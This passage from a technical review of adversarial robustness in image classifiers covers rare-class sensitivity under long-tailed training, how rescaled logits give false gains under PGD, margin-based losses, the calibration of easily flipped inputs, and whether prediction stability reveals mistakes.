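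The cosine classifier uses only the angle between the feature and weight vectors, not their lengths. It had the smallest boundary error but also the lowest clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was slightly lower than with no addition.

### False gains from rescaled logits

One method in the same comparison divides each class's weights by a power of the class size. This rescaling weakened a common attack called PGD (projected gradient descent) without making the network harder to fool. Robust accuracy rose from 29.3 to 39.1 percent under PGD but stayed at 28.2 percent under AutoAttack.

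PGD takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss. In terms of the features that enter the last layer, this direction is

Σ over wrong classes k of p(k) × [w(k) − w(correct class)]

where w(k) is the weight vector of class k. Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself in proportion to its probability. The wildlife photograph with logits of 4 for cow, 2 for deer and 1 for bobcat gives deer a probability of 0.114 and bobcat 0.042. The pull towards deer, the closest rival, is therefore weighted 2.7 times as heavily.

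Dividing all three logits by ten leaves the decision boundary unchanged but moves these probabilities to 0.320 and 0.289, so the attack pulls almost equally towards both rivals rather than concentrating on the easier one. Multiplying the logits by ten also leaves the boundary unchanged, but deer's probability drops to about two in a billion and the attack has almost no gradient to follow.

Wu and colleagues rescaled all the logits of a trained network and found that measured robust accuracy under PGD rose whether the logits grew or shrank, while accuracy under AutoAttack did not change. Rare-class results therefore need particular care, because several methods for imbalanced data rescale the weights and most published rare-class figures come from PGD.

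### The share of right answers lost in rare classes

*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports clean and PGD accuracy separately for the rarest classes. The table shows the results for an 18-layer network with plain adversarial training. Tiny-ImageNet-LT is a long-tailed set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and imbalance factor | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share of right answers lost |
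|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, 50 | All 10 | 52.7% | 29.3% | 44% |
| | Rarest class | 12.7% | 1.0% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 10 | All 100 | 42.7% | 17.3% | 59% |
| | Rarest 10 | 20.4% | 7.7% | 62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-LT, 10 | All 200 | 34.9% | 14.2% | 59% |
| | Rarest 20 | 15.8% | 5.4% | 66% |

On CIFAR-10-LT, the rarest class, trucks, is more sensitive. The network correctly classified only about one in eight truck images, and the attack made it misclassify more than nine tenths of those. On the other two datasets, rare classes have low robust accuracy mostly because their clean accuracy is low.

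The milder imbalance may explain part of the difference between datasets, but probably not all of it. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 50, a network trained with prior correction lost 54 percent of its right answers overall and 59 percent in the ten rarest classes.

Cho and colleagues also show how rarity alone can make a class more sensitive. In their model, each input has n features. Each feature averages +η in the common class and −η in the rare class, with a variance of 1 in both, and the common class is r times as frequent. The best classifier adds up the features and predicts the common class if the sum exceeds a threshold. With equal class sizes the threshold is 0. With unequal sizes it moves towards the rare class, to

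−ln r / (2η)

An attack that changes every feature by up to ε can move each class's average toward the other's by ε. The best classifier under attack therefore uses η − ε in place of η, which moves the threshold further, to −ln r / [2(η − ε)]. The attack weakens the evidence in the features, so the classifier relies more on the class prior.

With two features, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and a common class five times as frequent as the rare one, the feature sum averages −2 in the rare class. The threshold is −0.80 after ordinary training and −1.61 after adversarial training, only 0.39 from the rare-class average. The values in the table follow from their formulas.

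| Training | Rare-class clean accuracy | Rare-class robust accuracy | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal class sizes, either method | 92% | 76% | 17% |
| Ordinary, 5 to 1 | 80% | 55% | 31% |
| Adversarial, 5 to 1 | 61% | 33% | 45% |

After adversarial training with the 5-to-1 mix, the common class loses only 3 percent of its right answers. The features are equally informative about both classes, so the difference between the classes comes entirely from the position of the decision boundary.

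In this model, adversarial training makes the rare class less robust than ordinary training does. The researchers observed the same reversal on CIFAR-10-LT with a weak attack that changes each pixel by up to 2 brightness steps. The reversal does not occur at the usual limit of 8 steps, where Wu and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had a robust accuracy of zero.

### Random noise and the leukaemia study

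There is much less evidence from random noise. In *Link between Bias, Node Sensitivity and Long-Tail Distribution in trained DNNs*, Naseer and Shafique (2023) trained small networks with a single hidden layer to distinguish two types of leukaemia, ALL and AML, using five features per patient. About 70 percent of the 38 training samples were ALL. They used software that calculates the probability of a correct classification under noise, based on a formal model of the network.

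As the noise increased from 5 to 20 percent, the networks became gradually less likely to classify AML correctly, while their accuracy on ALL held steady. This fits the idea that rare classes are more sensitive, but the bias reversed when the researchers balanced the data. They deleted ALL samples at random until both types were equally frequent, and trained ten new networks. With little noise, these networks treated the two types about equally. With more noise, they became less accurate on ALL and remained almost perfect on AML.

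Naseer and Shafique conclude that class frequency is only part of the cause. One feature varied about 15 times as much among AML samples as among ALL samples. The networks trained on the original data were very sensitive to decreases in this feature for AML samples but hardly reacted to increases. A similar difference in another feature had no such effect on ALL, so the cause remains unclear.

The study is too small to support strong conclusions about deep networks. The training set contained only about 11 AML samples, and balancing it removed more than half of the ALL samples. This loss of data could have caused the new bias against ALL.

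### Rarity and difficulty

Classes differ in sensitivity even when they are equally common. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer network on the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset. The table shows the two hardest and two easiest classes under attacks limited to 8 brightness steps.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Share of right answers lost |
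|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 73% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 54% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 37% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 30% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points for cats but only 4.3 points for cars. Even among images that the network initially classified correctly, the attack changed the prediction for more than twice as large a share of cats as of cars. Class frequency cannot explain these differences, because every class had the same number of training images.

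Xu and colleagues explain the gap using two equally frequent classes, one more varied than the other. The best ordinary classifier already makes more errors on the varied class. Adversarial training moves the boundary closer to that class, which adds errors there and removes some from the less varied class. The boundary can therefore shift toward a varied class just as it can toward a rare one.

Sensitivity also depends on how similar the classes are. *DAFA* (2024) proves for a comparable two-class model that the gap in accuracy between an easy and a hard class shrinks as the classes move further apart, both with and without an attack. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) finds that cats and deer are the most vulnerable classes in its tests on CIFAR-10.

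Studies disagree about whether adversarial training creates these gaps or only widens them. Xu and colleagues call the gaps negligible after ordinary training, although their network's error rate was six times as high on cats as on cars. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found gaps in normally trained networks too, and concluded in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that adversarial training tends to increase them.

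Classes with similar clean accuracy can differ in their sensitivity to small changes. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) illustrates this with three classes that a classifier separates about equally well, although one lies much closer to a boundary. The paper proposes measuring the share of each class that lies beyond a given distance from the nearest boundary.

Results on CIFAR-10-LT mix the effects of rarity and difficulty, because the benchmark always shrinks the classes in the same order. At an imbalance factor of 50, it has about 1,360 training images of cats and 100 of trucks, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) found that cats were still the least robust class. Ships are the second-rarest class but one of the easiest. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested plain adversarial training at an imbalance factor of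 10, where ships had less than half as many training images as dogs. Accuracy without an attack was 64 percent on ships and 51 percent on dogs, and under PGD it was 17 and 15 percent. To separate rarity from difficulty, an experiment would have to make each class rare in turn.

### Larger margins for rarer classes

If the boundary lies too close to a rare class, training could deliberately move it away. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, calculated how far. They assume that the network classifies all its training images correctly, and define the margin γ of a class as the smallest margin among its training images. Learning theory then gives an upper bound on the error for new images of a class with n training images. Apart from a smaller term, the bound is proportional to

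1 / (γ × √n)

A class with few examples can compensate with a larger margin. With two classes, however, moving the boundary away from one brings it closer to the other, so γ(1) + γ(2) stays fixed. The task is to minimise

1 / [γ(1) × √n(1)] + 1 / [γ(2) × √n(2)]

At the minimum, a small shift of the boundary reduces one term by exactly as much as it increases the other, which requires

γ(1)² × √n(1) = γ(2)² × √n(2)

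Taking square roots shows that each margin should be proportional to 1/n^(1/4). For classes with 5,000 and 50 images, the rare class's margin should be 100^(1/4), or 3.16, times as large as the common class's. If the margins add up to 4, the best split is 0.96 for the common class and 3.04 for the rare one. Compared with an even split, this lowers the sum of the two terms from 0.078 to 0.061, although the common class's term doubles from 0.007 to 0.015.

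To apply this to any number of classes, Cao and colleagues subtract C/n^(1/4) from the correct class's logit during training, where C is a constant the developer chooses. The network must then raise that logit further to reach the same loss, and the extra amount is larger for rarer classes. The exact power is uncertain, because the best margins are proportional to 1/n^(1/3) if the error shrinks faster with more data than the bound assumes.

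The argument is about mistakes on new, unaltered images, and it does not show that rare classes start with smaller margins. A larger margin between logits protects against perturbations only if the logits do not also become more sensitive to changes in the input. When Wu and colleagues added class-aware margins of this form to adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

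### Methods since 2024

Wu's team combined prior correction, a cosine classifier, extra margins and a further training penalty in a method called RoBal. Yue and colleagues later added these parts to plain adversarial training step by step and found that prior correction alone did almost as well as the full method. Both versions reached 29.5 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the simpler one needed about half the training time and memory.

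They also found that robust accuracy peaked during training and then declined as the network overfitted. Randomly altering the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, largely prevented the decline and raised peak robust accuracy from 31.8 to 34.2 percent. Most alterations did not help on their own, but a varied mixture did, which supports their explanation that the network benefits from more diverse examples. The gains were largest in the five rarest classes.

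Cho and colleagues use a second network as a teacher. They build a balanced training set by repeating rare images and leaving out common ones, and train the teacher on it adversarially. The main network then learns from the full long-tailed data with prior correction, while also matching the teacher's outputs. These are the PGD results for trucks, the rarest class of CIFAR-10-LT, at an imbalance factor of 50:

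| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 12.7% | 1.0% | 92% |
| With prior correction | 63.2% | 22.0% | 65% |
| With prior correction and teacher | 73.8% | 36.9% | 50% |

With the teacher, the share lost on trucks was close to the 45 percent lost over all classes. Much of the rare class's extra sensitivity was therefore avoidable, even with only 100 original images. The paper's headline gain of 20.3 points over RoBal is measured at the end of training, when RoBal had overfitted. The gain was 3.8 points when each network was measured at its best point in training.

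*TAET* relies on the network's current errors instead of class sizes, so it can also help a class that is hard but not rare. It first trains for 40 rounds with ordinary cross-entropy, then switches to adversarial training with a loss that gives every class equal weight, penalises differences between classes and puts extra weight on those with the highest loss. At an imbalance factor of 10, Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on trucks was 77 percent without an attack and 27 percent under PGD, compared with 66 and 19 percent for prior correction. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 100 trucks, which would give each a standard error of 4 to 5 points. On the DermaMNIST skin images, accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over classes, rose only from 21.0 to 21.7 percent.

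The most recent method, RobustLT, changes the size of the perturbations used in training. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give rarer classes larger perturbations, which pushes the boundary away from them. The limit for class y is

ε(y) = (1 − α) × ε + α × ε × √(ln K(y)) / average of √(ln K)

Here K(y) is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, and the average is taken over all training images, so the mean limit remains ε. For CIFAR-10-LT, they set ε to 8 brightness steps and α to 0.3. With an imbalance factor of 100, the limit is then 5.6 steps for the largest class and 13.8 for the smallest. The perturbations also start at zero and grow during most of the training, which makes training more stable.

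At that imbalance factor, Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to a network that already used prior correction and varied training images. On the eight rarest of the ten classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.4 to 32.3 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 70.6 to 68.9 percent. The share of correct answers lost to the attack therefore dropped from 63 to 53 percent, and the improvement came entirely from lower sensitivity. At a factor of 50, robust accuracy over all classes also rose under AutoAttack, from 34.6 to 37.5 percent, so the gain there did not come from a weakened attack.

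## Whether sensitive inputs have worse calibrated confidence

Ordinary image networks tend to be more overconfident about images whose predicted class flips easily. This is the most direct evidence that sensitivity and poor calibration are correlated. But networks also misclassify these images more often, which may explain much of the pattern. Making a whole network less sensitive does not reliably improve its calibration and often leaves it underconfident.

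### Calibration from the most to the least sensitive images

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measured sensitivity separately for each test image. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The size of this perturbation estimates the image's distance from the decision boundary.

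They ranked the images by this length, divided the ranking into ten equal groups, and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. They did this for three networks, with accuracies of 91.4 percent on CIFAR-10, 79.2 percent on CIFAR-100 and 77.7 percent on ImageNet.

On all three datasets, accuracy and confidence rose from the most sensitive group of images to the least sensitive, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (ECE) was largest for the most sensitive images and close to zero for the least sensitive. ImageNet followed the same general trend, except that its most sensitive images were fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set reduced overfitting, but they did not test this.

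Each network was also trained five times from different random starting points to measure how much the predicted probabilities varied. If five runs give an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the sample variance is 0.05. Sensitive images had much higher variance on all three datasets. This is plausible because each run places the decision boundary slightly differently, which matters most for images close to it. The confidence for a sensitive image therefore depends partly on the random starting point.

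### What distance from the boundary already explains

Some of this pattern follows from accuracy alone. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a group with 99.5 percent accuracy can be overconfident by at most 0.005. In an overconfident network, the most stable images had to look well calibrated because nearly all the predictions for them were right. The network makes more mistakes on sensitive images, which leaves more room for overconfidence.

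An error in the overall scale of the logits can also produce the pattern. Suppose we double or halve all the logits of a perfectly calibrated two-class network. Every image keeps its distance from the boundary and its place in the sensitivity ranking. The table shows how confidence changes, starting with images on the boundary.

| Accuracy | Confidence, logits doubled | Gap | Confidence, logits halved | Gap |
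|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.692 | +0.092 | 0.551 | −0.049 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | +0.141 | 0.667 | −0.133 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | +0.088 | 0.750 | −0.150 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | +0.010 | 0.909 | −0.081 |

Doubling the logits makes calibration much worse for images fairly near the boundary than for stable ones, as in the experiment. But the doubling causes this error, not the sensitivity, and temperature scaling would remove it completely. Confidence stays well calibrated for images exactly on the boundary. This might also explain the ImageNet exception, although a network with 1,000 classes is more complicated.

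When the logits are halved, the images classified with 99 percent accuracy are worse calibrated than those classified with 60 percent accuracy. The relationship between sensitivity and calibration can therefore differ when the network is underconfident, even though the images and their order of sensitivity are the same.

Qin and colleagues plotted the ten groups for ordinary training and two kinds of label smoothing, but not for temperature scaling, so their plots do not show how much of the pattern would remain after correcting the overall scale.

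### Comparing images at the same confidence

A better test would compare sensitive and stable images that receive the same confidence. Sensitivity adds nothing about calibration if, for every confidence p and distance d from the boundary,

P(prediction is right | confidence = p, distance = d) = p

Suppose that, among images with confidence 0.80, the network is right on 70 percent of the sensitive half and 90 percent of the stable half. The ordinary calibration gap is zero because the network's overconfidence of 0.10 on the sensitive half cancels its underconfidence of 0.10 on the stable half. If the network is right on 80 percent of each half, sensitivity adds no information about accuracy beyond the confidence itself.

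*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) makes this kind of comparison for a different property, an image's closeness to the training data. It reports that, across 504 public models, calibration at a given confidence depends on this closeness, and that temperature scaling barely changes this dependence. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) states that systematic miscalibration on sparsely represented inputs is well documented.

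Regions with little training data can include rare diseases and other uncommon cases, so an input's distance from the training data may be more relevant to rare classes than its sensitivity is. The two are not interchangeable, since Hein and colleagues proved that predictions far from the training data can be extremely stable.

The margin is closer to sensitivity, and with more than two classes it can vary even when confidence is fixed. For a confidence p and K classes, the other classes share a probability of 1 − p. The margin is smallest if one rival receives all of it, and largest if all K − 1 rivals share it equally:

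ln[p / (1 − p)] ≤ margin ≤ ln[(K − 1) × p / (1 − p)]

At a confidence of 0.80 with 1,000 classes, the margin can be anywhere from about 1.39 to 8.29. An image with one strong rival class can therefore have the same confidence as an image with hundreds of weak ones.

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared a vision transformer's calibration across groups of ImageNet images with different margins but similar confidence. The model, ViT-B/16, tended to be more underconfident on groups with larger margins, so the margin contained information about calibration that confidence alone did not. The paper's correction method uses this information by choosing each image's temperature from its margin.

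They also found a correlation of 0.68 between the margin and the shortest successful perturbation on CIFAR-10. The two measures overlap considerably, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

In adversarially trained networks, margins and distances often rank images similarly. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) measured the rank correlation between the two in 32 such networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 in all but two networks. At 0.75, the two measures put about 87 percent of image pairs in the same order.

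For most of these networks, one ordinary pass therefore gives nearly the same ranking as a slow attack on every image. But Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a vulnerable image can lie on either side of the boundary, so being close to it does not mean the prediction is wrong. Kalita and Singh directly study whether using stability along with confidence finds mistakes better than confidence alone.

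### Softening labels according to sensitivity

Qin and colleagues used their finding to design a training method called AR-AdaLS (adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing). Ordinary label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and divides the remainder among the other classes. With Z classes and a smoothing strength ε, the targets are

correct class: 1 − ε + ε/Z

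each other class: ε/Z

With label smoothing at ε = 0.10 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at finite logits, so making them ever larger no longer reduces it. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same ε for every image, while AR-AdaLS learns a separate value for each level of sensitivity.

The method starts by attacking the training images and a held-out validation set to measure their sensitivity. It ranks each set and divides it into ten equal groups. All training images begin with a target of 1 for the correct class. After each pass through the training data, the method compares confidence and accuracy in each validation group and adjusts the target q for the matching training group:

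new q = q − α × (mean confidence − accuracy)

The constant α controls the size of the adjustment. The target falls if the validation group is overconfident and rises, but never above 1, if the group is underconfident. The method also keeps q above 1/Z, the probability a uniform guess would give each class.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 group has a target of 0.95, a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.70. With α = 0.005, one of the settings in the experiments, the update is

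new q = 0.95 − 0.005 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.94925

The other nine classes share the remaining 0.05075, so each gets a target of about 0.00564. The equivalent smoothing strength is

ε = (1 − q) × Z / (Z − 1) = 0.05075 × 10/9 = 0.0564

One update barely changes the target, but 200 updates with the same gap would lower it by 0.15. In practice, the gap should shrink as the network learns from the softer labels.

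Sensitivity is more practical than confidence for forming the groups. A large network can be nearly 100 percent confident about all its training images, so confidence hardly separates them. The attacks are needed only during training, and the network classifies test images in the usual way.

### Results with AR-AdaLS

The table gives ECE in percent, so 2.49 means 0.0249. All methods used the same wide residual network design. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and an ensemble averages the predictions of several networks.

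| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 |
| Ensemble of four ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 |

The most informative comparison is between adaptive smoothing with one group and with ten, because it isolates the effect of grouping by sensitivity. Grouping halved the error on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the error by 0.38 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.31 between training runs with one group.

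Temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, achieved most of the gain on CIFAR-10. It did much worse on CIFAR-100 than in the 2017 tests by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, which used a different network. AR-AdaLS might therefore have a smaller advantage in another setup.

The differences were larger on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. The ECE values for these images, again in percent, are averages over many types of corruption. AR-AdaLS measured sensitivity only once here, on an ordinary network, to save computation.

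| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.7 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | – | 14.0 | – |
| Label smoothing | 10.1 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 9.6 | – | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 6.4 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 6.5 | – | 4.2 |

On CIFAR-10, one AR-AdaLS network was about as well calibrated as an ensemble of five. Qin and colleagues suggest that easily attacked training images are often unusual, so softening their labels makes the network less confident about other unusual images. But on CIFAR-100, the method did no better than temperature scaling until they remeasured sensitivity during training, which lowered its ECE to 13.2 percent.

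An ensemble that averaged the predictions of five separately trained AR-AdaLS networks was underconfident, because averaging lowers confidence when networks disagree. Choosing the soft labels from the ensemble's average predictions avoided this and reduced ECE on corrupted images to 4.4 percent for CIFAR-10 and 4.0 percent for ImageNet.

These results show that sensitivity is a useful way to sort training images, but not that it is the best one. *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* (2023) estimates each image's difficulty without attacks and uses that estimate to decide how strongly to discourage confident predictions. It reports that ECE fell by more than 50 percent on ImageNet and accuracy rose slightly. A direct comparison would train the same network separately with ten groups based on sensitivity, on difficulty, and on margin. If all three worked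 equally well, sensitivity would probably be serving as a measure of difficulty.

### Calibration of adversarially trained networks

If sensitivity caused poor calibration, adversarial training, which reduces sensitivity, should improve it. Adversarial training does usually lower confidence. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained versions of the same designs. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, even on unattacked images.

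On clean CIFAR images, the adversarially trained networks were less confident than the ordinary ones, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well. Under a gradient-based attack, the ordinary networks became more confident in wrong answers than in right ones, while the adversarially trained networks' confidence still separated the two.

Grabinski and colleagues also report a mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. A value of 0.67 is too high for ordinary ECE, because an overconfident network's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, which is usually below 0.10 on this dataset. The high value may come from the adjustable power in their formula, which, when set high, emphasises the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of the average gap.

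ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy for 23 adversarially trained networks. On clean images, 21 were underconfident, by 0.06 to 0.39, and the other two had gaps close to zero. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks was right on 93 percent of images but underconfident by 0.27, which implies a mean confidence of about 0.66.

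A two-class calculation explains why adversarial training can have this effect. Among images that look alike, let z be the share that belong to class A, and let a be the probability that the network gives to A without an attack. Suppose an attack can lower the probability of whichever class is correct by β. The average loss under attack is

−z × ln(a − β) − (1 − z) × ln(1 − a − β)

At the minimum, a small change in a lowers one term as much as it raises the other, so

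z / (a − β) = (1 − z) / (1 − a − β)

Solving for a gives

a = z − β × (2z − 1)

Without an attack, β is 0 and the best probability is z, which is perfectly calibrated. If z is 0.90 and β is 0.20, the best probability is 0.74, so the network is right on 90 percent of these images but underconfident by 0.16. The lower confidence guards against a very large loss on the 10 percent that belong to the other class, where an attack could otherwise push the correct class's probability close to zero.

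The calculation assumes that training reaches this minimum and that attacks can move both classes' probabilities by the same amount. Real networks may not meet either condition. Still, the calculation shows that adversarial training can worsen calibration on clean images even when the training works as intended.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy* and found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error. In 11 matched pairs, adversarial training raised the study's combined calibration measure from 0.0056 to 0.0068, though the statistical evidence for this increase was weak.

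The choice of models can reverse the result. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison on three older convolutional designs, similar to those in the 2022 study, adversarial training reduced mean ECE from 0.272 to 0.088. The wider set included transformers and ConvNeXt, so findings from older networks may not apply to newer ones.

The strength of the attack also matters. Another training recipe uses longer training and more varied images, but no adversarial examples. Networks trained this way for 600 rounds were better calibrated than standard versions and kept 47 percent of their accuracy under simple attacks, compared with 12 percent for the standard versions. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, they kept only 5 percent, compared with 3 percent. Their better calibration therefore had little to do with resistance to strong attacks.

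Adversarial training looks more useful for calibration on corrupted images. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training lowered ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.166 to 0.105 and still helped after temperature scaling. Lower confidence probably accounts for part of the gain, since corruption reduces accuracy. Adversarial training also improved calibration on clean images in *Soften to Defend* (2024), but ECE on attacked images rose rapidly as training continued.

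These studies compare whole networks, while Qin and colleagues rank images within one network. Every network could be worst calibrated on its sensitive images even if the more robust networks were no better calibrated overall.

### Newer networks and rare classes

No published study appears to have repeated the ten-group ranking on newer, underconfident networks, such as the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested. Guo, Tao and colleagues came closest with ViT-B/16, but they grouped images by margin instead of by the shortest successful perturbation. They found the most underconfidence at large margins, so stable images may be the worse calibrated ones in some newer networks.

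Research on small input changes has mostly looked for overconfidence. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* that few studies address underconfidence under slight perturbations, and they add underconfident examples to training. AR-AdaLS can do little to correct underconfidence because it cannot raise the target for the correct class above 1, the value ordinary training already uses.

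The ranking also provides little evidence about rare classes, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have equally many training images per class and ImageNet is close to balanced. Qin and colleagues did not report calibration by class either. Testing for a link between sensitivity and poor calibration on rare classes would require training networks on long-tailed data and comparing sensitive and stable predictions that have the same predicted class and confidence.

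Such a test might reveal serious errors among the stable predictions. In the earlier wildlife example, the network labels the largest-margin photographs "cow" with 0.994 confidence, but on the balanced test only 76 percent of them show cows. If the logits respond equally to changes in every photograph, these predictions are the most stable, yet they are overconfident by 0.23. Softening the labels of easily flipped images would not correct this error, which comes from the change in class mix. Zhong and colleagues instead set the amount of smoothing by class size.

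## Whether stability under small changes reveals mistakes

One way to test a prediction is to alter the input slightly and check whether the prediction changes. If a network labels a photograph "deer" but switches to "cow" after a two-degree rotation, the first answer looks like a guess. The test needs no correct labels or access to the network's inner layers, so anyone who uses a classifier could run it. It would be most useful for catching mistakes that the network makes with high confidence, but it rarely exposes them on ordinary images because the margin already contains most of the same information. It works better on noisy or attacked images, but misses many mistakes on rare classes.

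### How the stability score works

Kalita and Singh apply their six mild changes, from a slight rotation to JPEG compression, to each image. They record its label stability, the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same, and the average amount by which the confidence moves. They then combine the two:

stability score = ½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − mean confidence change)

Suppose five of the six changes leave the prediction at "deer" and the confidence moves by 0.09 on average. Then the label stability is 0.83 and the score is (0.83 + 0.91)/2 = 0.87.

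The confidence term ignores which class the classifier predicts. If every small input change flipped the prediction from "cow" at 0.90 to "deer" at 0.90, the mean confidence change would be zero and the score would still be 0.5. Kalita and Singh tried three other versions of this term, and the best raised the average AUROC for frozen convolutional networks only from 0.819 to 0.833.

The experiments used small photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10), pictures of landscapes and streets (Intel-Scene), and retinal scans (OCTMNIST). Each evaluation covered 1,000 test images, and running each setup with three random seeds gave 201 evaluations in total. The table shows how well each score separated right predictions from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. "Frozen" means that only a new final layer was trained on the dataset.

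| Networks | Evaluations | Confidence | Stability score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, frozen | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformers, frozen | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed designs, frozen | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Small ensembles, frozen | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

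Plain confidence did better than the stability score in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057, with a 95 percent interval of 0.043 to 0.073. The stability score also requires seven passes through the network instead of one, which made it 8 to 15 times slower in practice.

Label stability is a coarse measure. With six changes it can take only seven values, and most images keep their label under all six, which gives many right and wrong predictions the same score. These ties are only part of the problem, because the combined score takes many more values and still falls short.

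The test was weakest on high-confidence predictions, where a user would need it most. About 15 in 600 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90 were wrong. Label stability separated these mistakes from the correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.508, hardly better than guessing. The stability score had an AUROC of 0.692 and the margin 0.773.

A badly calibrated network can also have a high stability score. Kalita and Singh trained one final layer for only 50 steps. The resulting network was right on 79 percent of images, with a mean confidence of 0.26. Its mean stability score was still 0.945, because confidence that is low everywhere hardly changes.

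Stability looks much more informative for comparing whole networks. In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) compared 150 ImageNet models by rotating test images. A model's score on each image is the square root of the product of its confidences before and after the rotation, or zero if the predicted class changes. The average score over the test images correlated with accuracy at above 0.9 on each of several test sets. However, the score includes confidence. When Deng and colleagues measured only how much the softmax outputs changed, the correlation was weak on three of the four test sets they compared. A correlation between networks also does not show which of one network's predictions are wrong.

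### Why stability adds little to the margin

A perturbation flips a prediction only if the logits move far enough to close the margin. The margin is known before anyone alters the image, so any new information must come from how far, and in which direction, the logits move. Kalita and Singh turn this into a condition. Suppose that, among images with the same original logits, the changes move right and wrong predictions in the same way:

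P(logit changes | logits, right) = P(logit changes | logits, wrong)

Then stability cannot alter the chance that a prediction is right:

P(right | logits, stability) = P(right | logits)

Suppose 100 images have identical logits and the network classifies 80 of them correctly. If small changes to the images flip a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, they flip 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The network was then right on 80 percent of the flipped images (20 of 25) and 80 percent of the stable ones (60 of 75), so stability doesn't help identify its mistakes. If the changes still flip a quarter of the right answers but half of the wrong ones, the network was right on 67 percent of the flipped images and 86 percent of the stable ones, so stability does help.

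Kalita and Singh sorted the images from each of 84 evaluations into ten groups by margin, so that they could compare predictions with similar margins. Within these groups, the size of the logit change separated right from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 0.515, and it beat guessing in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. Label stability had an AUROC of 0.535. Overall, wrong predictions change label more often than right ones, mainly because they have smaller margins.

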